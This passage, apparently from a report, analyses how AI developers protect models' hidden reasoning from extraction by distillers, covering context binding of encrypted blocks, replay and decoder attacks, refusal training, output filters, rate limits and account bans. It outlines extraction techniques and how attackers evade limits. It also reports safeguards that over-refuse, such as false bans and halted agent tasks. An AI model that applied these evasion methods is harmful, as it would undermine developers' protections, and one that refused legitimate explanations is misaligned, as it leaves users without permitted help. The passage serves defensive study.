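Forking is the easiest to preserve. If a customer returns to the point just after block A and asks for a train instead of a taxi, both branches share the history up to that point, so A remains valid in each. The check fails only if the customer's software gives the new branch a different session number or changes the shared history.

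Compaction removes part of that history. Suppose a customer replaces the turns containing A and B with a short summary but keeps the recent turn containing C. The server can no longer compute C's fingerprint because the reasoning in B is gone. It could seal C again with a new fingerprint, but it would also have to update every block after C.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. Instead of requiring that no block be missing, the server checks only that the remaining blocks are in their original order. They propose doing this with a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until a single one, the root, represents the whole set. For four blocks:

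$$\text{root}=H\big(H(H(A)\parallel H(B))\parallel H(H(C)\parallel H(D))\big)$$

If compaction removes A and B, the server can keep their combined fingerprint, $H(H(A)\parallel H(B))$, and discard the blocks. When C and D come back, it combines their fingerprints with the one it kept. If the result equals the root, C and D are unaltered and in their original positions.

This saves a lot of space, since a fingerprint is typically 32 bytes and a trace can run to tens of kilobytes. But the developer has to store the root for every conversation, so the API is no longer strictly stateless. The server could instead encrypt the root and give it to the client. Panfilov and colleagues describe the design but do not report building or testing it.

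The tree also can't show whether the summary accurately describes the deleted turns. If the client writes the summary, an attacker can use it to change the context while keeping a genuine block. Anthropic's solution is to write the summary itself. Since 14 September, its API has been able to return a signed summary that the client sends in place of the old messages, and reasoning in the recent turns can stay valid. The summary also needs protection, as Xint's attack on OpenAI's compaction feature showed.

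The paper makes two incompatible suggestions for handling model switches. In the main text, it suggests that a server could reject any block from a different model. In the appendix, it treats a switch to a cheaper model as another branch of the tree, so a block's context never has to refer to the model. The appendix's design would still allow the decoder attack, because an attacker could ask Opus a question and then switch the same conversation to Haiku. The developers' one-way rule is a better compromise, because customers keep the earlier reasoning when they upgrade but can't pass it to a weaker decoder.

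### Accepting each block only once

Panfilov and colleagues also propose that a server never accept the same block twice, within a session or across sessions. This would stop replay completely, but honest clients of a stateless API also resend their blocks, as with block A in the taxi example.

Longer sessions show how badly the rule would fit. The public logs that the researchers decoded contained 47 blocks per session on average. If each request produces one block and resends all earlier ones, a session of that length involves

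$$\frac{47\times46}{2}=1{,}081$$

submissions of a block. Only 46 of these are the first time that the server sees the block again, so the rule would reject the other 1,035, or 96%. It would also prevent forks, and a client that lost its connection could not safely repeat a request.

The server would also have to keep a list of the blocks it had accepted. It could send fresh copies of all earlier blocks with each response and cancel the old ones, but a client that missed one response couldn't use its history. The rule makes more sense with server-side storage, where the client sends only new messages. With a stateless API, the practical alternative is to accept a block repeatedly as long as everything before it is the same.

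### Replacing keys and re-signing old archives

New rules for sealing blocks don't affect blocks already in circulation, so the developer also has to retire the keys that sealed them. It starts sealing new blocks with a new key and eventually refuses every block whose header lists the old key.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the server accept both the old and new formats for a limited period, so that customers who need to can still resume old sessions. During that period, a customer could submit an archive and get it back sealed under the new key, with the account and session included. An attacker could also keep decoding blocks from public logs until the period ends, so the developer has to weigh its customers' convenience against the privacy of people whose data is in those logs.

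The developer should re-sign an archive only for the account that created it. It is hard to tell which account that was, because an old block does not identify its owner and a stranger who downloaded the log has an exact copy. The developer could compare the archive with its own request records, if it has any. It would need some other proof for zero-retention customers, who were promised that no such records would exist.

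A developer can also revoke individual blocks after suspicious replays, as Panfilov and colleagues suggest. Honest customers would hardly notice. Similarly, Anthropic's newer models can ignore a thinking block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. This implies that the server can identify which account produced at least some blocks, even where it still allows other accounts to use them.

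### What the developers have deployed

Anthropic has introduced its restrictions one model at a time since September. Anthropic documents the following rules for its own API:

| Model that produced the block | Other models that can read it | Works in unlinked accounts? | Who gets the check on earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | No | All accounts |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | New accounts |
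| Opus 5.5 | Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Yes | New accounts |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No | New accounts |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No | New accounts |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and older | Every Claude model | Yes | None |

Anthropic says the account restriction protects customers whose transcripts leak and makes it harder for distillers to move their collections to new accounts after a ban.

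The last row is surprising because Anthropic's documentation still allows Haiku 4.5 to read Opus 4.8's blocks, even though Haiku 4.5 decoded Opus 4.8's reasoning in the original attack. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their results by August, so something else must have stopped the attack, such as a filter, refusal training or an undocumented check. Luca Beurer-Kellner attributed the developers' fixes to stricter checks on session and model, but Anthropic's published rules for these older models include no such checks.

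If the current model or account can't use a reasoning block, Anthropic's server leaves it out without an error or a charge. The block stays in the client's history, so a customer who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back regains Fable's earlier reasoning. If the messages before a block have changed, the request fails by default, but the customer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead. The model then continues without that reasoning, which can make it slower and more expensive.

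Many ordinary programs make changes of that kind. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists several, including deleting or reordering a turn, rebuilding the list of tools, and inserting a reminder for one turn and then removing it. Compaction by the client is probably the most common. Anthropic advises treating the history as append-only, with new messages added at the end and the rest left unchanged. It has created features for the usual exceptions, such as adding tools partway through a conversation and giving instructions for only one turn.

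Developers who remove a password from an old message must now also delete every thinking block after the place where the password first appeared, according to Anthropic's instructions. They lose some useful context, but those blocks might contain the password anyway.

A strict check can also reject legitimate conversations when the server has a fault. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), an incident report from 23 January, describes blocks failing verification when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. Anthropic advised customers to keep each conversation on one platform until it found a fix. Even then, some blocks produced during a period of up to eight hours could cause errors on another platform. This happened before the newer restrictions, which give the server more reasons to reject a block.

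OpenAI has published a shorter description of its rules for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. ITHome reports that the API ties each model's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a client edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after that message. In the taxi example, changing the flight tool's result from "delayed" to "on time" would make the API discard blocks B and C but keep A, because A came before the result.

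Older OpenAI models with weaker safeguards can't read the two new models' reasoning, so attackers can't use them to decode it. OpenAI also restricts the reuse of reasoning between sessions, models and organisations. In its tests, OpenAI found far fewer successful attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, but it had also strengthened the model's training and filters, so the results don't show how much these restrictions contributed.

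Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Javaheri and colleagues explain how Google stopped replay on Gemini. A Microsoft service still had the flaw when Javaheri and colleagues tested it, which shows that a developer has to apply its restrictions on every platform that can open its blocks, including those run by other companies.

### Replays that look like ordinary use

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain does not stop someone who replays an entire conversation in order. They argue that it still makes extraction much harder, because the attacker needs the full session rather than one captured block. This is true for an attacker who has found only part of someone else's long agent session, but the chain offers little protection against a competitor who creates the conversations and so already has the full sessions.

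Suppose a competitor asks a strong model 10,000 maths questions, each in a separate conversation. Each conversation consists of one question, one answer and one block of encrypted reasoning, and the competitor has all three. It can send them back unaltered with a new message at the end. The account, session and earlier messages all match, just as they would if an honest customer asked a follow-up question.

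Model isolation still matters in this case because it stops the competitor from switching to a weaker decoder. The new message has to go to the model that wrote the reasoning or to another that the developer trusts to read it. But the server must decrypt the reasoning for that model, and no form of binding controls what the model writes next.

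## Refusal training and output filters

Encryption protects a reasoning trace only while it is outside the developer's servers. Once the trace is back in a model's input, the model can repeat it like any other text. Encryption doesn't protect reasoning from the current request, because the model writes its answer directly after that reasoning and can repeat it.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse attempts to extract its hidden reasoning, screens incoming requests, and checks both the answer and the data that the model passes to tools, so that one safeguard may stop what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same approach to safety in general, where other layers can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff if one fails.

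### Training the model to refuse

IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI uses adversarial training to teach its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an automated agent attacks the model and training strengthens its resistance while preserving its ability to do legitimate work. To train a model against extraction in this way, a developer would need examples of real extraction attempts and of legitimate questions that resemble them.

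According to Okdiario, OpenAI trains its models to withhold their reasoning but still give legitimate explanations. In the tie problem, for example, a model works out that the chance of drawing a pink tie is 2/5. If a student asks why, the model should explain that 8 of the 20 ties are pink, but it should refuse a request for an exact transcript of its hidden reasoning. A developer can train this behaviour by scoring only the visible reply, which avoids directly rewarding the model for tidying up its hidden reasoning.

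Refusal training stops an extraction attempt only if the model recognises it, which is less likely when the attempt is unlike anything in the model's training. In its tests of harmful requests, OpenAI checked for a similar weakness by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

Instructing a model to keep its reasoning private works less well. Qu and colleagues tested a stronger system-level instruction against disclosure and let their tool-call attack adapt to it. The attack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on DeepSeek's model, compared with 66.4% in their main test without the instruction.

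### Screening requests and answers

A request classifier runs separately from the model, so it can stop an extraction attempt that the model would have obeyed. The developer can update the classifier without retraining the model. But it can only catch requests that look suspicious, and the strong model never receives a suspicious request in a replay attack.

Output checks can catch a leak even if the request looked harmless. The developer has an advantage over others because its server holds the real trace and can compare the output with it. Panfilov and colleagues mention filters that look for matching stretches of text.

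It is hard to decide how much overlap between the trace and the answer a filter should allow. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked out that 8,139,881 is 1,627 × 5,003, the trace and the answer both had to contain 5,003, and a good explanation would repeat the whole factorisation. Blocking every short match would therefore block good answers, but blocking only very long matches would let parts of the trace through.

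Timing is a further problem because most services stream their answers, sending each piece while the model is still writing the next, and the server cannot take back text that the client has already received. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware. Holding text back delays the answer. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the server always keeps the latest 200 for inspection, the user sees everything two seconds late.

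Research on a related problem suggests that no single filter suits every model. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares ways of catching personal data that models repeat in their reasoning or answers, including fixed rules, a simple statistical classifier, GLiNER2 (a small model that picks out items such as names) and large language models acting as judges. Claude Opus caught the largest share of leaks, but GLiNER2 gave the best protection when the researchers weighted leaks by severity. Both were markedly weak on some models, such as DeepSeek-R1. The study covered only word-for-word leaks of personal data, but a filter for reasoning traces may also need adjusting to each model's style.

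A filter that checks only the model's answer would miss text the model sends to a tool, which is the route Qu and colleagues used. According to Okdiario, OpenAI's output classifiers also covered this text by November.

Some legitimate tool inputs contain reasoning too. A company might require its travel agent to record why it made each booking. In the taxi example, the model would write that the flight now leaves at noon and the user wants to set off two hours earlier, much as it did in its trace. A filter has to let that sentence through, because blocking it could stop the agent mid-task.

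### OpenAI's before-and-after test

In the test that OpenAI reported in November, six attacker models launched automated attacks on its combined safeguards and adapted their attempts to the system's responses. IT之家 calls this a black-box test, meaning that the attackers could send requests and read the results but had no access to the system's internal workings. OpenAI averaged the success rates across the six attackers:

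| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Neither the August replay fixes nor the model's resistance to harmful requests was enough to keep GPT-6 Astra's reasoning private. The model came out after those fixes, and its system card calls it OpenAI's most robust frontier model to date. Some of the successful attacks may have used the compaction flaw, which OpenAI did not fix until October, but the published descriptions do not identify the techniques.

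It is also unclear what counted as a success, because Okdiario, IT之家 and Asianet Newsable report the rates without saying how much of a trace an attacker had to recover, or how accurately. Under Qu and colleagues' 90% standard, an attacker who recovered half a trace would have failed, even if that half contained a password or the most useful part of the method. OpenAI's 0.2% rate is much more reassuring if the company counted any leaked passage as a success.

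The improvement reflects a new model, more training, new classifiers and tighter API restrictions, and OpenAI's figures do not separate their effects. Context binding cannot explain the fall from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning in the current request, because an attack within a single request does not involve returning an encrypted block. That fall must have come mainly from the model and its filters. For earlier reasoning, binding may also have contributed.

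The gains against extraction probably came from measures aimed specifically at extraction rather than from a general improvement in the model's resistance to manipulation. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests the GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then adjusted what the models would refuse.

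A very low combined rate does not require any one layer to be excellent. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attempts, a request classifier stops 80% of the rest, and output checks stop 90% of what remains. The share that succeeds is

$$0.1\times0.2\times0.1=0.002=0.2\%$$

These figures are invented, and multiplying them works only if the share each layer stops doesn't depend on what the other layers missed. In practice, an unusual request that confuses the model may also confuse the classifier.

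### What 0.2% means for a persistent attacker

An attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, the formula for a model's repeated attempts at a maths problem, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies here too. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of at least one success is:

| Attempts | Reasoning from an earlier request | Reasoning from the current request |
|---|---|---|
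| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 99.99% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would have a 50% chance of recovering the dangerous detail in the reasoning behind one refusal after about 350 attempts on the same conversation. Repeated attacks on the current request are less useful because the model generates a different reasoning trace each time.

A competitor who wants training data needs thousands of successes, so the lower rate makes collecting it much more expensive. Collecting 10,000 traces of earlier reasoning would take about 18,500 attempts at a 54.0% success rate and 5 million at 0.2%. Making 16,000 attempts, the number of extraction requests that OpenAI counted in July, would yield about 8,600 traces at the higher rate and 32 at the lower one.

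These estimates could be far too high or too low, because an average does not show how the successes are distributed. If each of 500 techniques works once in 500 attempts, the attacker can expect hundreds of failures for every trace recovered. If one technique always works and the other 499 never do, the average is the same, but an attacker who finds that technique can use it on every trace until the developer stops it. The unnamed company that tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude was looking for such reliable techniques. Success might also depend on the trace. If a few traces are easy to recover and the rest are impossible, repeated attempts would achieve little.

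If one attempt in OpenAI's test was a long exchange in which the attacker adjusted its approach several times, 500 attempts could mean thousands of requests. A real attacker must also recognise a success without the original trace for comparison. Withholding the token counts, a defence that Qu and colleagues considered, would make this harder, but customers who pay by the token need the counts.

The calculation also assumes that the developer does nothing while the attempts continue, but the developer can close accounts and update its filters. Attackers can improve too, and skilled people might find methods that OpenAI's six attacker models did not.

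OpenAI has a more informative test for harmful requests. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, the attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Similar results for extraction would show how quickly the protection weakens under repeated attack, without assuming that attempts are independent.

### The cost to honest users

Refusals and filters can also block people who have no interest in the hidden trace. Phrase-matching apparently triggered the 2024 warnings that PC Gamer reported. Current classifiers are presumably less crude, but some ordinary requests still resemble extraction attempts, such as a teacher asking for every step of a proof or a programmer asking why an agent deleted a file.

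Extraction attempts are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of every million requests are extraction attempts, a classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Roughly ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. A developer can reduce the harm by using an alarm to trigger a closer check instead of an immediate refusal, though the check takes time and computing power.

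The reports on OpenAI's November test do not say how often the new safeguards stopped legitimate requests. OpenAI says its protections against distillation now more closely resemble those it uses for biology and cybersecurity, and its cybersecurity safeguards have had clear drawbacks. Before GPT-6 Astra's general release, the company warned that these safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt long agent tasks, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. Infobae reports that OpenAI considers the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work because their limits are stricter.

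Better training can reduce refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests on sensitive subjects, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the same for questions about its reasoning. A model could score 0.2% on the extraction test by refusing to explain anything, so interpreting the rate also requires a measure of how well the model answers honest requests for an explanation.

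### Models and services with weaker protection

The July replay attack showed that developers do not protect all their models equally. Extra checks are harder to afford on a cheap model, because a classifier with the same cost per request adds little to the price of a leading model's answer but could be a large part of the price of a small model's.

OpenAI's reported rates are for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also strengthened the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol and, according to Okdiario, is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Until that work is complete, customers who stay on GPT-6 Astra have weaker protection for their model's reasoning, including any secrets in it.

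Partner-run services are also harder to protect, because the partner's system may not include the developer's filters. As of the end of September, OpenAI's next step was to give partner-hosted models the same protections as its own products, according to Tom's Hardware. In the meantime, a weak filter on an older model exposes only the reasoning that the model can still read, which does not include GPT-6.2 Astra's. A partner hosting GPT-6.2 Astra would still need the full set of filters, because that model can always read its own reasoning.

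## Rate limits, account bans and identity checks

Even a filter that stops 99.8% of extraction attempts eventually lets one through if the attacker can keep trying. Developers therefore also limit how much each account can do, close accounts that break the rules, and ask some customers to prove who they are. An attacker with money can weaken all three measures by getting more accounts.

### What a rate limit counts

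A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make, or how many tokens it can use, in a set period such as a minute or a day. When the account reaches the cap, the server rejects further requests until the next period begins. The server only has to count usage and doesn't need to determine what any request is for.

Rate limits are a real obstacle for someone with a single account. Panfilov and colleagues' cost estimate allows 24,000 tokens of input and output to decode each trace. Under a cap of one million tokens a day, an account could decode about 41 traces a day and would need eight months to decode 10,000.

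With 240 accounts, the same job would take one day. If an attacker wants to make $C$ requests and has $N$ accounts, each with a limit of $L$ requests a day, the job takes

$$T=\frac{C}{N L}\ \text{days}$$

If the developer halves $L$, the attacker can cancel the effect by doubling $N$. Rate limits also do little against an attacker who wants only one password from one encrypted reasoning block, since that may take only a few requests.

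### How little each account has to do

The campaigns reported in 2026 spread their requests over thousands of accounts:

| Campaign | What the total counts | Total | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July campaign against OpenAI | Requests with an extraction pattern | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |
| Moonshot's forwarding to Claude | Customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
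| Xiaomi's campaign against Claude | All requests attributed to it | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba's peak against Claude | All exchanges attributed to it | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |

These averages are not directly comparable. OpenAI counted only requests that matched a pattern, so the same users may have sent many other requests that would also count towards a rate limit. OpenAI also reported "users", which may not match accounts exactly. Moonshot's total covers requests that it forwarded for its customers, and Anthropic does not say whether the same accounts also ran the replays.

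Averaging over the full period can also understate the daily use of short-lived accounts. The Moonshot accounts handled an average of about 56 requests each over the ten days. If a typical account lasted two days before Anthropic banned it, it handled about 28 requests a day while active.

Even 28 requests a day is light use for an honest programmer. The public logs that Panfilov and colleagues decoded contained an average of 47 reasoning blocks per session, which suggests a similar number of requests. A cap low enough to slow Moonshot's accounts would therefore stop an ordinary coding agent partway through its first task.

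Alibaba's accounts would have been easier to limit. Each made 850 exchanges a day, or about one every 100 seconds around the clock. A cap of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba to use 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep the same pace. But it would also have stopped honest customers after about two agent sessions, so a developer could apply such a low cap only to accounts it already had some reason to distrust.

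### Finding accounts that belong together

To find a coordinated campaign, developers look for signs that apparently separate customers are working together.

One sign of extraction is repetition. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. OpenAI followed similar patterns in July when it expanded its investigation from 4,000 users to 15,000.

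Accounts can also share a payment method or an internet address, or send their requests at the same times. DeepSeek's accounts did several of these things in the campaign that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek was load balancing, or spreading work evenly so that no account did too much or held up the rest. This coordination helped DeepSeek stay under the limits, but it also helped Anthropic connect the accounts.

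eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists sudden jumps in usage and unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions as further signals suggested by the US agencies' September advisory. It recommends combining these with account, payment and network records, because an operator can spread its activity across several services.

Session replay leaves a more specific sign. A normal client sends the same encrypted reasoning block many times, but always after the same messages. If a block appears in two unrelated conversations, or on two unrelated accounts, somebody has probably copied it. A server could detect this by keeping a short fingerprint of each block and its context for a few weeks, without storing any reasoning. Some duplicates have innocent explanations, such as a researcher resuming a published run, so a duplicate is better treated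 as a reason to investigate than as proof.

Attackers can weaken most of these signals. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot's forwarding was probably even harder to recognise from the prompts, because real people had written them for their own purposes. In such cases, a developer has to rely more on the accounts' connection and payment details than on their prompts.

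### Honest customers who look suspicious

Researchers, evaluators and heavy users do many of the same things as distillers. An evaluator running a benchmark sends hundreds of questions in one format. Safety researchers who study extraction send the same prompts that developers are trying to catch. As eSecurity Planet points out, large business workloads can also produce some of these signals, so volume alone does not establish misuse.

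A ban reported on OpenAI's developer forum may have been a mistake. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, Yobelock reports losing an account for distillation after running more than 100 automated tests of prompts for marketing copy, some of them on OpenAI's own evaluation platform. More than two weeks later, Yobelock had still not received a useful answer from support. The post gives only Yobelock's side, and OpenAI may have had other evidence, but the work described is ordinary.

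Students at one university may share an internet address, and colleagues may share a company card. If the developer links accounts on such evidence and bans the whole network at once, one wrong inference can cut off everybody in the group.

日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic said in October that it wrongly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, while OpenAI's November post gave no such figure. Anthropic also acknowledged that it charges for the requests it blocks. Its error rate doesn't cover bans, which do more harm when they are wrong, because a customer can rephrase a blocked request, but somebody who loses an account may also lose access to a product built on it.

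### Bans and the supply of new accounts

OpenAI has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to Okdiario, and the pace rose markedly in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of linked accounts. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the aim is for distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

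That is a realistic aim, because a ban makes each request more expensive even if the attacker comes back. Suppose that a working account costs $c$ dollars to set up, may send $L$ requests a day and survives for $d$ days. If the attacker uses the full limit, the accounts add

$$\frac{c}{L d}\ \text{dollars per request}$$

A hypothetical $10 account that makes 100 requests a day costs 2 cents per request if it lasts five days. If the developer finds and bans it after one day, the cost rises to 10 cents, more than the 7.2 cents that Panfilov and colleagues estimated for decoding a trace with Haiku 4.5. Rate limits and bans therefore reinforce each other, because the most an account can collect is its daily limit multiplied by the number of days it lasts.

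OpenAI's enforcement figures do not show how much its bans have raised these costs, because ten thousand closed accounts could belong to many operators or to one that keeps opening new ones. The bans did not end the demand. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported in October that Chinese labs were trying to extract the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released after the July campaign.

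Most large distillers buy access from proxy services instead of registering accounts themselves. These services, known in China as "transfer stations", resell American models to people who cannot get them directly. Anthropic says the services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, set up with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

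Reports differ on how quickly attackers regain access after a ban. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that proxy services replaced banned accounts within hours, but Anthropic's February post on the same campaigns gives no time. In a separate case involving a platform for biology researchers, Anthropic reports that a banned operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

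### What identity checks add

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from handing over documents, but Anthropic has to notice those accounts first.

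An identity check confirms who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Someone using a stolen API key benefits from its owner's reputation. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks. A shell company can also be properly registered, as MiniMax's reseller may have been. Anthropic said the reseller had no obvious links to MiniMax, so a routine check of its documents might have found nothing wrong.

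This is one reason to regulate resellers separately. OpenAI requires them to get approval in advance, which lets it ask them who their customers are and how they handle abuse. The requirement gives honest resellers a reason to police their own users, but it doesn't directly affect resellers that hide what they are doing.

### Why cloud partners need the same rules

Customers can reach many models through the developer's own API, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer several companies' models in one place. If each service counts usage separately, an attacker with accounts on three of them gets three allowances. A ban on one service may leave the others open. eSecurity Planet reports that the companies named in the US advisory switched access routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

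The biology platform took advantage of such a gap. After Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. A service that keeps no record of requests has little to search when someone later reports a suspicious pattern.

Partners can also see things the developer cannot, such as who pays the bill. In an early example from autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and both companies then blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. In the July 2026 campaign, OpenAI again worked with outside providers to stop accounts whose traffic passed through their services, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI now advises other developers to agree on common enforcement standards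 with their partners, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Conversations that somebody else collected

A company can avoid the developer's account controls by buying conversations instead of generating them, as SenseTime did. The buyer needs no account, and the developer cannot see the sale.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes harvesting conversations through third-party services as much harder to prevent than direct attacks, because the users are legitimate. A developer might detect a proxy service that exists to harvest conversations, but an ordinary app that quietly sells its logs is harder to spot because it has real customers, varied requests and a valid payment card. To catch it, the developer would probably need a tip-off or a contract that lets it audit what the app does with its data.

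Purchased logs normally contain answers and perhaps reasoning summaries, which are useful for training but don't reveal the hidden trace. If the logs also contain encrypted reasoning blocks, as many published logs do, closing the account that produced them doesn't affect the copies. A buyer still needs an account to decode the blocks, so bans can interfere only at that stage.

### Sharing indicators, and the least protected provider

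The same proxy services often supply several distillers and sell access to several developers' models. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that discovers an operation can therefore help the others by sharing details that identify it, such as internet addresses and prompt patterns.

Companies share some of these indicators through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI shared its July findings with the Forum and through government channels, and according to Johnson, it said other AI models had the same replay vulnerability. Anthropic also exchanges indicators with cloud providers and the authorities. Companies have to share addresses and card numbers quickly, because these stop being useful as soon as the attacker replaces them. If one company wrongly identifies a researcher as a distiller, the others could come to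 suspect that researcher too. The Forum says in its brief that it does not want to discourage legitimate uses, including authorised distillation.

Sharing matters more if attackers move to whichever provider protects its models least. In the clearest example, Zhipu employees switched from Claude Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because, Anthropic says, they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected that model, but Zhipu still got help from two other strong ones. A single case cannot establish how often this happens, and attackers lose capability by moving when the easier target is a less capable model.

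Just Security argues that all such private defences are triage, because a company that copies a model faces almost no legal or commercial consequences. A ban closes the company's accounts, but the company keeps the data it has already collected. The article therefore calls for US sanctions on the Chinese labs and on the operators of the proxy services. Sanctions on a proxy operator could affect several distillers at once, but the government would first have to identify the people behind a service that opens its accounts under false names.
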